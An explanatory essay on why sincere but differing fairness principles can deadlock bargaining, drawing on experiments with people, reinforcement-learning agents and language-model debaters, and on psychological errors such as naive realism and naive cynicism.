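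In 23 of the 45 Vienna pairs, the two fairness judgments could not both be satisfied. A small bias will have caused some of these conflicts, but most would probably have arisen without it, because people differed about how much weight to give the old salaries. The lottery experiments provide even less evidence of bias, because they did not measure what either player privately thought was fair.

Losers in Vienna also gave up more than pure self-interest would predict. Equal division was an obvious and respectable rule that would have paid them more, yet they mostly thought it unfair to the winner. A clear standard that both sides accept can apparently outweigh the bias from a person's role, at least when the role changes the payoff by only a few euros.

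### When money outweighs both rules

People may also have a fairness ideal and not bargain by it. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, had participants produce a joint surplus through their own work and then bargain over it without a fixed procedure. They considered production that depends on effort, talent and luck, which leaves room for many ideals. Suppose that on another project Ruth brings in $40, of which $30 comes from effort and $10 from talent. Omar brings in $60, of which $10 comes from effort, $20 from talent and $30 from luck. Ruth's fair share of the $100 is then

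- $40 if each should keep what they brought in,
- $50 if they should share equally,
- $57 if shares should match effort and talent combined, or
- $75 if shares should match effort alone.

All four rules are impartial, so Omar can sincerely defend a share from $25 to $60, depending on which rule he holds. If he says in advance that only effort should count and then demands $60 because he brought in $60, his demand doesn't follow from his ideal.

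This is close to what the experiment found. In a 2013 working paper, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos report that participants' bargaining claims departed significantly from the fairness ideals they had stated. When one partner had produced more than the other, the claims were strongly related to performance instead. The published version concludes that the participants bargained opportunistically. In Vienna, by contrast, people's judgments after the quiz predicted much of what they did. The difference may be due to what the researchers asked, since a general ideal about effort and luck commits a person to less than a specific figure written down just before the talks.

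Players in the lottery experiments also used fairness strategically. In one version, only the $20 player knew both prizes, and the $5 player knew this. The $20 player could have revealed the larger prize so that the two could equalize their expected winnings, but Crawford reports that most refused. That left equal tickets as the only rule both players could apply. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most accepted 50 tickets anyway, which Crawford attributes to fear that the talks would otherwise collapse. Agreeing to a prominent rule therefore doesn't show that both parties thought it fair, and one of them may have hidden the facts that supported the alternative.

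Holding out for the other rule brought the $5 players no overall gain. Roth found that when players were unsure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but reached fewer deals, and the two effects cancelled out. Konow's averages lead to the same result if we treat them as the terms of completed deals. When neither player knew both prizes, the $5 player got 52 tickets in the 89% of negotiations that ended in a deal, or about 46 tickets per negotiation. When only the $5 player knew both, that player got 64 tickets in the 72% that ended in a deal, again about 46 per negotiation.

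The $20 player's average fell from about 43 tickets per negotiation to 26, which reduced expected winnings from $8.50 to $5.20. Roth takes the $5 players' unchanged average as evidence that their aims were not unrealistic. They would have done no better on average by asking for less, even though their demands caused more negotiations to fail and left the two players with less in total.

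## Deadlock between sincere and unbiased fairness ideals

Suppose Ruth would favour proportional division and Omar would favour equal division, however much of the work each had done. She asks for $70 and he asks for $50. Both judgments are sincere, neither is self-serving, and neither partner wants to hurt the other, but they can still fail to agree and leave with $20 each.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where parties differ over which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that would benefit them all. Whether the disagreement ends in impasse depends largely on how much each party minds getting less than they think is fair.

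### When no division suits both

Suppose each person values a deal at the money they get from it, minus b times any shortfall from what they think is fair. If b is 2, Ruth values $60 at $60 − 2 × $10 = $40, because $60 is $10 less than she thinks is fair. If b is 0, she cares only about money. Suppose also that a breakdown costs them only money, so each values it at $20.

Let P be the total, f₁ and f₂ the shares that the two parties think they should get, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement payoffs. Neither party's fair share is below their disagreement payoff. The first party will accept an amount x below f₁ if

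x − b(f₁ − x) ≥ d₁, which is the same as x ≥ (d₁ + b × f₁) / (1 + b).

This minimum lies between the party's disagreement payoff and their fair share, and it moves towards the fair share as b rises. The second party's minimum has the same form. A deal can satisfy both only if the two minimums add up to no more than P, which simplifies to

b(f₁ + f₂ − P) ≤ P − d₁ − d₂.

The right-hand side is the surplus, and the bracketed term on the left is the amount by which the two claims together exceed the total. For Ruth and Omar, the surplus is $60 and the claims exceed the total by $20. The condition is therefore 20b ≤ 60, so no deal suits both of them if b is more than 3.

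| b | Least Ruth will accept | Least Omar will accept | Shares for Ruth that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20 to $80 |
| 1 | $45.00 | $35.00 | $45 to $65 |
| 2 | $53.33 | $40.00 | $53.33 to $60 |
| 3 | $57.50 | $42.50 | $57.50 only |
| 5 | $61.67 | $45.00 | None |

The formula is an illustration, not an estimate of how much real people care about fairness, but it shows that the outcome depends on who holds which principle. If Omar had done 70% of the work, he would still have asked for $50, and Ruth would have asked for $30. Their claims would have added up to $80, so they could have agreed whatever the value of b.

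Suppose half of all people favour each rule, regardless of their role. Then a quarter of pairs would be in Ruth and Omar's position, a quarter would be in the reverse position, and half would agree on the rule. Self-serving bias makes pairs like Ruth and Omar more common, but some would exist without it.

The two parties may also care about fairness to different degrees. If Omar's b were 0, he would accept anything above $20, and Ruth could have her full $70. One flexible party is enough to make a deal possible, though that party is likely to get a smaller share.

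Ruth and Omar can also miss a deal that both would accept. If b is 2, Ruth's share has to fall within a range less than $7 wide, and neither of them knows how much the other cares about fairness. Ruth might make a final offer of $63 for herself and $37 for Omar, expecting him to accept. He refuses, although both would have accepted $57 for her and $43 for him.

### Whether walking away ends the unfairness

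Birkeland and Tungodden (2013) prove more generally, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, that if two people's fair claims add up to more than the total, and both care enough about fairness, no deal is better for both than disagreement. If the claims add up to exactly the total, some deal is always better for both. Two fair-minded bargainers therefore sometimes have no deal that suits both, whereas two selfish ones always do, because they would take almost any share over nothing.

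Their main example has two executives dividing a bonus. The first produced four times as much as the second, but at such a low price that it brought in only a quarter of the money. The first thinks the bonus should be split by amount produced, for a share of 80%. The second thinks it should be split by money brought in, for a share of 75%. In their formula, the loss from unfairness grows with the square of the distance from the fair share, multiplied by a weight like b. With a weight of 8, the first executive needs at least 54% and the second at least 50%, which add up to more than the whole bonus, so they cannot agree.

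Birkeland and Tungodden argue that a weight of 8 is realistic, because earlier studies estimated average weights of 6.0 in a bargaining game and 7.7 in a dictator game. In the example, the executives still cannot agree at 7.7. But at 6.0, the estimate from the bargaining game, they need only about 51% and 47%, which leaves a small range of possible deals.

Birkeland and Tungodden's own experiment didn't produce a deadlock of this kind. Participants typed text at different rates of pay, then made alternating offers to divide their joint earnings, which shrank by 4% each time someone rejected an offer. When partners differed in output or pay rate, 22 of 97 negotiations lasted more than five rounds, compared with 1 of 15 when both were the same. Birkeland and Tungodden note that long negotiations typically ended in equal shares, and suggest that people may care less about fairness as talks go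 on.

Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, instead attributes impasse to a proposer who wrongly assumes that the responder shares her idea of fairness. She models an ultimatum game in which the two players have different disagreement payoffs. Each dislikes being further behind the other than they think is fair, whether or not they make a deal. In this model, some offer is acceptable to both players whenever there is a surplus. If the players know everything else about each other, talks fail only when the proposer makes this mistake about fairness.

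Suppose the two are dividing $100, and without a deal the proposer would get nothing and the responder $40. She thinks $50 each is fair. He thinks he should get his $40 plus half of the $60 surplus, or $70. Each feels a loss of $1 for every dollar by which the other is further ahead than they think fair, and neither minds being ahead. He will then accept any offer of at least $60. She would offer up to $80 to avoid a breakdown, which would leave her with nothing and $40 behind him. But if she assumes that he also thinks $50 is fair, she will expect him to accept $46.67. She offers that, he refuses, and the $60 surplus is lost.

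Kohnz calls people biased if their own idea of fairness gives them more than the other person's idea would. By that definition Ruth and Omar are both biased, although their judgments don't depend on their roles. Her explanation therefore requires only a proposer who is mistaken about what the other person believes, not self-serving bias in the sense that matters here. A frank conversation might correct the mistake.

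The two models differ on whether walking away ends the unfairness. If Ruth hates getting less than $70 whether or not she makes a deal, leaving with $20 is worse for her than accepting $50. She will then accept anything above $20, however large b is, and the deadlock disappears. If she instead objects to agreeing to an unfair deal, she can avoid that by leaving. Birkeland and Tungodden's examples use the second assumption, which they admit is open to dispute.

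Refusals in the ultimatum game rule out the simplest version of the first view, that people are just trying to reduce their own shortfall. Someone who turns down $2 out of $10 ends up even further from $5. But Kohnz's model can explain these refusals, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing and so closes the gap between them. The refusals are therefore consistent with either model.

Kohnz also cites an experiment in which responders refused 45% to 48% of offers when the players had unequal disagreement payoffs, compared with around 20% in ordinary ultimatum games. Responders lose less by refusing if they still receive some money, which could explain part of the difference. But that can't explain another experiment she mentions, in which responders refused about half the offers even though only the proposers had a disagreement payoff. Conflicting ideas of fairness are a plausible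 reason, but the experimenters didn't ask either player what they thought was fair.

### Learning agents that follow different principles

Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in AI agents that learn by trial and error. They were concerned about companies that train negotiating systems separately. Even if each company chose a reasonable principle, the systems might fail to cooperate when they negotiated with each other because the principles differed.

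In the simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. The players repeat the game, so they have many chances to match.

Stastny and colleagues describe principles as welfare functions, formulas for scoring how good an outcome is for everyone together. Three well-known welfare functions each give a different answer here.

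| | First player's average | Second player's average | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A coin both can see decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Three impartial functions favour different options. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs and favours B. The egalitarian function counts only the smaller payoff and favours S. Nash's function is the product used in his bargaining solution, and it favours tossing a fair coin.

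In games like the one above, impartiality leaves more than one answer because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for B, and 2 and 3 for S, a fair coin would be the best choice under every impartial welfare function. Impartiality can still rule out some demands. If one outcome gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second outcome higher, even though the second player would gain a point from it.

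The researchers trained agents in four games. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, and in the dilemmas these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse.

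One bargaining problem was a video game in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Both players must step onto a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. A "disagreement coin" is red or blue, and only the player of that colour can take it. Always collecting cooperation coins gives the highest total, but an agent that also cares about equality will sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin.

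The agents in this game used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned to play under its own welfare function, and learned a punishment strategy that minimised the other player's reward. It switched to punishment when the other player seemed to break the rules. To an agent trained to maximise the total reward, a disadvantaged player who takes a disagreement coin can look like a cheat. Stastny and colleagues found that agents treated some of this principled play as defection and punished it. People can misread one another similarly.

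The agents did not make this misreading in the game with B and S. Nobody gains by failing to match in that game, so they did not treat a mismatch as cheating. But they also had no way to respond to a mismatch, and kept failing to match.

In the coin game, Stastny and colleagues scored pairs of agents on a scale where 0 meant a complete failure to cooperate and 1 meant the best result under at least one of the welfare functions. Two agents that maximised total payoff scored 0.82, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. With one agent of each kind, the score was 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. A likely reason, as with Ruth and Omar, is that the agents' claims conflict when each agent's principle favours its own player but not when it favours the other player.

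These results show that different principles can cause failure without any bias, but not how often they do so in practice. Stastny and colleagues chose the games for their conflicts and gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards. In the game with B and S, some agents trained to maximise the total learned to choose S instead, and the researchers discarded them. Real developers might not notice this training failure, and their agents might happen to agree more often.

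### Agents that can change their principle

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was a norm-adaptive policy, a strategy that can follow different principles in different circumstances. Their version gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one, and works as follows:

1. The agent picks one welfare function from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays by it.
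2. It checks whether the other player's moves fit a different welfare function. If they do, it picks again from its set and does not punish.
3. If the other player is defecting and not just following a different principle, the agent punishes it.

Suppose both players in the game with B and S accept either the utilitarian or the egalitarian function, and each picks again at random after a mismatch. They have an even chance of matching on each attempt, so on average they will fail once before they settle on B or S. Two agents who each held to a different principle would fail every time.

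One flexible agent can be enough to avoid deadlock. In the coin game, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 or 0.91 when one agent became flexible, depending on which one. In the game with B and S, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap.

But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts both principles and meets an agent that accepts only one, they will use that one. In the game with B and S, a flexible first player who meets a second player that always chooses S will get 2 points per round instead of 4. A company might therefore want its own agent to be stubborn and everyone else's to be flexible.

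| | Second player is flexible | Second player always chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First player is flexible** | About 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| **First player always chooses B** | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each company does better with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. So the companies have a new bargaining problem over whose agent should be flexible, and if both choose stubborn agents, both get nothing.

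People face a similar temptation. Birkeland and Tungodden show that, under Nash's solution, someone getting less than their fair share would get more if they cared more about fairness. In the formula used for Ruth and Omar, Nash's solution is the midpoint of the range both would accept. If b is 1 for both, Ruth gets $55. If hers rises to 2, she gets $59.17. If his then rises to 2 as well, she gets $56.67, and the range has shrunk from $20 to less than $7. Each has a reason to care more about fairness, or to appear to, but if both do, a deal may become impossible.

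Better programming can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose a utilitarian first player meets an egalitarian second player, and each principle is stable when both players hold it, meaning that neither could gain by switching strategy. The first player can then average no more than 2 points, because otherwise an egalitarian first player would gain by switching to the utilitarian strategy, and the egalitarian agreement would not be stable. By the same reasoning, the second player can average no more than 1. Averages of 2 and 1 are possible only if the players choose B together in a third of the rounds, choose S together in a third, and fail to match in the rest. An agent that did better than this against agents with other principles would no longer be safe from exploitation by them.

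Without special care, the result can be far worse than this limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that some strategies that are ideal under their own fairness principle lead both players to punish each other indefinitely when the players' principles differ.

### Language models with ethical instructions

Developers can give a language model an ethical aim in words instead of a formula. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, did this in 600 simulated debates about a hospital emergency. In each debate, two agents proposed how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and operations among eight patients. One agent could consult a philosophical text, such as John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, that supported one of six ethical views. The other agent had no assigned view in half of the debates, and in the rest it was instructed to favour patients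 by race, sex, wealth and similar traits.

After three rounds, each agent submitted a final allocation, and the two were often still far apart. In one pairing, the first agent had a text by the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off, and the second had no assigned view. The first agent's allocations gave the worst-served patient at least some amount of 67% of the resources they needed, compared with 37% in the second agent's. When the second agent instead had discriminatory instructions, the figures were 59% for the first agent and 6% for the second.

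Chaki and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that fairness emerges from the debate because the agents' joint allocation can meet standards that neither would have met alone. However, they report scores only for individual agents, not for a joint allocation. Their statistical tests also excluded allocations that exceeded the available supplies, which may have removed some of the clearest failures.

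One debate they describe shows such a failure. The agents agreed by the second round on who should get intensive care, the ventilator and surgery, but they kept disagreeing about one drug. Each raised the amount for some patients without lowering it for others. Only 45 units of the drug were available, but their final proposals allocated 50 and 53.

This experiment is only a partial test of deadlock between sincere ideals. No debate paired agents assigned different ethical views, and an agent instructed to discriminate is not following an impartial principle. The agents also lost nothing by disagreeing, so the study does not measure how often they would reach an impasse. A closer test would assign each agent a different impartial principle, specify what both sides lose without a deal, and then swap the principles between roles.

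An agent given an ethical text may also fail to adopt the intended aim. Agents given the utilitarian text scored 5.17 on the study's utilitarian measure, below the 5.54 scored by agents given a text that favoured disadvantaged people. Two companies' agents could therefore behave differently under the same principle, or much the same under different ones. The study used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are much less capable than current models, and current models may follow such instructions more closely.

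Chaki and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. But the theorem doesn't imply that a particular pair of agents must fail to agree. For example, Ruth and Omar could have reached a deal if b had been 2, even though the theorem would still hold.

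Training agents to negotiate with each other might help. Chaki and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which Anantaprayoon and others trained language models to resolve moral dilemmas by negotiating with copies of the same model towards a shared objective. But agents that share an aim are the easier case, as Stastny and colleagues' results show.

### Why not simply compromise?

One might object that rational parties would settle halfway between their claims. Ruth would then get $60 and Omar $40, both much more than $20.

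People often compromise. In Gächter and Riedl's experiment in Vienna, far more pairs held incompatible fairness judgments than failed to agree. Birkeland and Tungodden quote the political theorist Jon Elster, who wrote that opposing norms can be reconciled if the parties "let self-interest override honour". Self-interest seems to be strong enough to do this for most people when the stakes are a few euros.

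If b is above 3, however, refusing every compromise is rational for at least one of them, given what they care about. Objecting that nobody should care so much about fairness would challenge their values, not their reasoning. If b is between 2 and 3, some deals suit both, but the halfway deal does not. At 2.5, for example, Omar needs at least $41.43, so he would refuse $40 but accept $42, and Ruth would accept the other $58.

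"Split the difference" is also ambiguous. It can mean meeting halfway between the two claims, which gives Ruth $60. But if she had asked for $90, the same rule would have given her $70, so it rewards exaggeration and is hard to defend as neutral. Economists also use the phrase to mean that each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. That gives Ruth and Omar $50 each, which is what Omar wanted, so Ruth would see it as giving in.

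Kohnz describes an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that shows how such rules can conflict. A proposer could offer the responder either 12 or 15 points out of 20. A responder who refused got 10 points and left the proposer with nothing. An offer of 12 was more than half and more than the responder would get by refusing, but 24% of responders turned it down. Only 4% turned down 15. Agreement added 10 points to the total, and splitting that surplus equally would have given the responder 15, so those who refused 12 may have thought it unfairly low. Falk and colleagues attributed the refusals to spite, and Kohnz accepts that the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

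A coin toss has the same problem, because someone who accepts Nash's welfare function would choose it in the game with B and S. A utilitarian can object that it lowers the average total from 5 to 4.5, and an egalitarian can object that it leaves the worse-off player with 1.5 instead of 2. They might accept the coin toss anyway because they prefer it to getting nothing, but they would then be following a further principle about how to settle disagreements of principle. Stastny and colleagues call this a higher-order norm and point out that parties can disagree about these norms too.

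## Mistaking a different fairness view for bad faith

When Omar asks for $50 because he believes in equal shares, Ruth may decide that he is trying to cheat her. She then has reason to punish him as well as to want $70, which makes their dispute about principle harder to settle. Psychologists trace this mistake largely to naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are and that people who disagree must therefore be ignorant, irrational or biased.

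Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, credit this account to Lee Ross and Andrew Ward. In Ruth's case, the reasoning would run as follows:

1. I see the matter as it is, and $70 is a fair share for me.
2. Reasonable people who know the same facts will agree.
3. Omar does not agree, so he must be missing some facts, reasoning badly or biased.

Ruth believes she sees the matter as it is. She may be right that she did 70% of the work, but her view that pay should follow work is a judgment rather than an observation, and her role may have shifted it without her noticing.

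Reasonable people may disagree with Ruth even if she is unbiased, because equal division and proportional division are both impartial rules. Her list of explanations for Omar's view leaves out the possibility that he knows the facts, reasons well and holds a different principle. Even if Omar is biased, he isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, since a biased person believes what he says. To accuse him of bad faith, Ruth has to assume that he knows $50 is more than his fair share and asks for it anyway.

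Omar can make the same argument, starting from $50, and conclude that Ruth is the biased one. They can't both be seeing the matter as it is, so the argument must mislead at least one of them.

People don't always assume the worst right away. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, an article about Ross's views, describes people who think their opponents would agree if they listened, and who decide the opponents are biased when they listen and still disagree. Ruth might explain again how much work she did. Omar has never disputed that, so he still asks for $50, and Ruth rules out the kindest of her three explanations.

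### Four related errors

Psychologists have named several errors that can make an honest opponent look dishonest.

| Error | Meaning | What Ruth might think |
|---|---|---|
| Naive realism | Taking one's own view to be a direct view of how things are | "Anyone can see that $70 is fair." |
| Bias blind spot | Seeing bias more readily in others than in oneself | "He wants $50 because it pays him more. I want $70 because it is right." |
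| Naive cynicism | Expecting others to be more self-serving than they are | "He will claim he did half the work." |
| Reactive devaluation | Valuing an offer less because the opponent made it | "If he is offering me $60, it must be a bad deal." |

The bias blind spot arises partly because people use introspection to check themselves for bias. Ruth can ask herself whether the extra money has influenced her, but bias tends to work outside awareness, so she will probably find only her reasons. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, identifies this reliance on introspection as one main source of the blind spot and naive realism as another. People also give less weight to others' introspection than to their own. Ruth may dismiss Omar's report that he has thought hard about it and honestly believes in equal shares, even though the same kind of evidence convinced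 her of her own sincerity.

Warning people about this bias may not help. In *I AM Being Fair*, a study of personal conflicts, researchers led participants to favour someone they liked, but the participants still reported that liking had not influenced them. In a further experiment, participants failed to correct for the bias even after the researchers explained it and asked them to.

### How far apart opponents think they are

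In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested whether political opponents overestimate how much they disagree. They gave Stanford students a one-page account of the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit by a car while fleeing a group of white men in Howard Beach, New York. The 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 political neutrals rated whether statements about the case were true. They also predicted the average ratings of the study's liberals and conservatives. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (most hostile to the victim) to 100 (most hostile to his pursuers).

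| | Liberals' score | Conservatives' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| As liberals predicted | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| As conservatives predicted | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| As neutrals predicted | 74 | 33 | 41 |

All three groups thought the gap was about four times its actual size. None of the 20 conservatives was as hostile to the victim as any group had predicted the average conservative would be. The neutrals exaggerated the gap too, and conservatives were wrong about other conservatives, so taking a side did not cause the exaggeration. Mediators might also overestimate how far apart two parties are.

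Both sides also thought politics had influenced other people more than themselves. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated its influence at 4.2 for themselves and 5.5 for conservatives, while conservatives rated it at 3.7 for themselves and 5.7 for liberals. In a study of abortion, Robinson and colleagues similarly found that participants admitted their philosophical beliefs had influenced them, but were more willing to describe other people's views as political. Ruth could likewise believe that her own rule is a matter of principle and that Omar is using his as an excuse.

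Opponents exaggerated only some of their differences. In the abortion study, 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life students in a psychology class said whether they expected certain results from tighter abortion laws. For three harmful results, such as more deaths from illegal abortions, the two sides' average agreement rates differed by 19 percentage points. Pro-choice students had predicted a gap of 45 points and pro-life students a gap of 30. But for two benign results, such as the adoption of most unwanted babies, the actual gap was 37 points, slightly more than either side had predicted.

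The samples were small and came from one mostly liberal campus. Some participants may also have pictured a typical activist when Robinson and colleagues asked them for a group's average. Nobody was bargaining, so the experiments don't show that exaggerating differences prevents deals. They do suggest how it could, because someone who greatly overestimates the gap between the two sides' views may stop looking for a deal that both could accept.

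In Kohnz's account of impasse, a proposer makes the opposite error of assuming that the responder shares her idea of fairness. Robinson and colleagues argue that both errors come from naive realism. Before the other side has spoken, someone who thinks she simply sees what is fair will expect it to agree. Once it disagrees, she will think it biased, and may assume that the bias affects its views on everything else.

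People may misjudge their opponents most on the values they themselves care about most. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, which also studied disputes over abortion and politics, found that people perceived more disagreement about their own side's central values than about the other side's. If rewarding effort is central to Ruth's view of fairness, she may think Omar rejects it entirely, when he accepts it but gives it less weight, as many of the quiz losers in Vienna did with performance.

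### Expecting others to claim too much credit

Naive cynicism is more about people's motives than about how far apart their views are. *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment* (Kruger and Gilovich, 1999) studied married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players. Participants divided responsibility for good and bad joint results between themselves and others, then predicted how the others would divide it. They expected the others to take more credit for good results, and less blame for bad ones, than the others actually did.

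The prediction is plausible, since people do overestimate their own contributions, but they may do so only because they remember their own actions best. A cynical spouse who hears an inflated claim about the housework may mistake a gap in memory for an attempt to look good. If the two then bargain over who should do what, the cynical spouse will respond as if the other had lied.

### The same offer from the other side

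To detect reactive devaluation, researchers present the same proposal but change who supposedly made it. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) gave Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by Israelis. Participants rated it less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In another study, Maoz and colleagues found that both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

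It can be reasonable to consider who made an offer. A peace plan is long and vague, and its author may know how some clause will work in practice, so a reader could sensibly look harder for traps in an opponent's plan. But an offer of $60 out of $100 has no hidden clauses and is worth the same whoever makes it. Ruth might still infer from Omar's offer that he would have accepted less, which is a reason to ask for more but not to think $60 is less fair. If she would have called $60 fair from a stranger but calls it an insult from Omar, she is devaluing the offer because of its source.

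### From a sincere demand to a feud

Suppose Omar sincerely asks for $50, and Ruth thinks it is a trick. She raises her own demand to $80 and threatens to tell the client how little he did. Omar knows he was sincere, so he sees her response as an unprovoked attack and refuses to discuss anything below $50. Ruth takes his refusal as proof that he never meant to be reasonable.

His refusal is poor evidence, because her threat helped to cause it. It should make her more suspicious only if someone who is posturing would be more likely to respond that way than someone who is sincere. Suppose she thought the chance that he was posturing was 50%, and that 60% of posturing people and 80% of sincere people would refuse after such a threat. His refusal should then reduce her estimate to

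(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

These percentages are invented, but sincere people would plausibly be more likely to refuse, because they are defending a conviction, while someone who is only posturing can back down.

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, tested the links in this sequence, which they called a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes several of the experiments. The more participants disagreed with a university president's views on affirmative action, the more biased they thought she was, whether her position was moderate or extreme. Other participants said how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Nearly all preferred cooperation, but those who had read that the senator was prone to bias were more willing to attack the senator's credibility. Participants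 also thought an opponent who used aggressive tactics was more biased than a cooperative one, and were more inclined to respond aggressively to that opponent.

Kennedy and Pronin found experimental evidence that seeing others as biased makes people more aggressive, and that acting aggressively makes people look biased. But the participants described what they would do in imagined political disputes, where they had no surplus to lose. They were also judging bias, which is a less serious charge than Ruth's accusation of deliberate bad faith.

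A bargaining experiment provides better evidence that people disbelieve honest claims and lose money as a result. In *Cynicism in Negotiation*, Ert, Creary and Bazerman (2014) had Harvard students trade pairs of cards drawn from a pack numbered 1 to 100. The buyer paid 100 points, at 5 cents a point, for a pair worth the sum of its numbers. The buyer saw only the lower card, which was 40. The other was equally likely to be anything from 41 to 100, so the pair was worth 110.5 points on average, more than its price.

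When the seller was a computer that sent no messages, 79% of 48 buyers bought the cards. When the seller was a person who had a minute to persuade them by text, only 45% of 38 buyers did. Yet when sellers stated the value of the higher card, they told the truth 90% of the time. Thirteen sellers truthfully reported a card high enough to make the purchase profitable, but only seven of them made a sale.

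Ert and colleagues then compared human sellers who could send messages to buyers with human sellers who could not. Buyers bought from 55% of those who could and 75% of those who couldn't, so the attempt to persuade seems to have caused much of the suspicion. This comparison is statistically weaker than the first. Buyers who thought the seller was trustworthy were more likely to buy, but they gave their opinion after deciding, so some may have been justifying a refusal.

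These messages concerned the value of a card, which the buyer could eventually check, but nothing would reveal whether Omar sincerely held his idea of fairness. The buyers also only refused a sale and did not punish anyone. So bargaining experiments support the link from an honest claim to costly suspicion, but the evidence for the later links comes from imagined disputes. It is plausible that a feud over fairness would follow the whole sequence, but this is an inference. The learning agents that punished each other's principled play show a similar pattern without any beliefs about motives, because they were programmed to treat certain moves as cheating.

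### What charity can cost

Sometimes the suspicion of bad faith is correct. It would have been correct about the proposers in Bicchieri and Chavez's study who hid an unfair offer behind a coin toss. *Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts* (Tsay, Shu and Bazerman, 2011) reviews cases in which people expect too little self-interest from others and cases in which they expect too much. For instance, buyers who overlook a seller's motives often pay far more than a product is worth.

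Suppose Omar says he will take no less than $50, and Ruth can either accept that or make a final offer of $65 for herself and $35 for him. He will take the $35 if he is posturing, but if he is sincere, he will walk away and each will get $20.

| | Omar is sincere | Omar is posturing |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth accepts his demand | She gets $50 | She gets $50 |
| Ruth insists on $65 | She gets $20 | She gets $65 |

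If Ruth wrongly trusts him, she loses the extra $15 she could have had. If she wrongly suspects him, she loses $30. Let p be the probability that he is posturing. If she cares only about money, she should insist on $65 when

15p > 30(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

Suppose the true probability is 40%, but naive cynicism leads her to put it at 75%. She will insist and get an average of 0.4 × $65 + 0.6 × $20 = $38, $12 less than if she had accepted his demand. If Omar is sincere, he will also lose $30.

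Different stakes can justify more suspicion. If Ruth would get $40 without a deal, wrongly suspecting Omar would cost her only $10, and she should insist whenever p is above 40%. The Program on Negotiation's *Building Trust in Negotiations* warns that trusting too much can lead to large losses, while being too sceptical can mean missing large gains, and the right balance depends on which loss is greater.

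Ruth could also test which kind of Omar she is facing, for example by asking which rule he would want if he had done most of the work. With p at 40% and her original $20 without a deal, a perfectly reliable test would raise her average from $50 to 0.4 × $65 + 0.6 × $50 = $56, so it would be worth up to $6 to her. Real tests are less reliable, so they would be worth less.

The calculation treats p as fixed, but Ruth's behaviour can change it. In this example, Omar loses nothing by posturing, since he can always back down and take the $35. If Ruth became known for accepting any demand that sounded principled, more people would make such demands, and trust that made sense with strangers could start losing her money. But she can believe that Omar is sincere without giving him everything he asks for. If she thinks he would accept $42, she can offer that and explain her own principle without accusing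 him of lying.

### How AI agents might read an opponent

None of these experiments used language-model agents as bargainers, so they provide no direct evidence of whether such agents mistake a sincere fairness claim for bad faith. An agent's view of its opponent's motives is also separate from its view of what is fair. Ruth's agent might judge impartially that $60 is fair and still treat every request for more as a trick, or it might believe everything Omar's agent claims, and either mistake would hurt Ruth.

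Researchers could adapt the methods above to measure this. An agent would read negotiations and estimate the probability that each claim was sincere. The researchers would know which claims were sincere because the other side had given its real view of fairness in a private channel. If the agent's estimates averaged 40% when 70% of the claims were sincere, it would be too cynical. Researchers could test for reactive devaluation by attributing the same offer to the agent's own principal, a mediator or the opponent. The agent would also have to continue bargaining to show whether its suspicion changes its offers, because suspicion that never does would do little harm.

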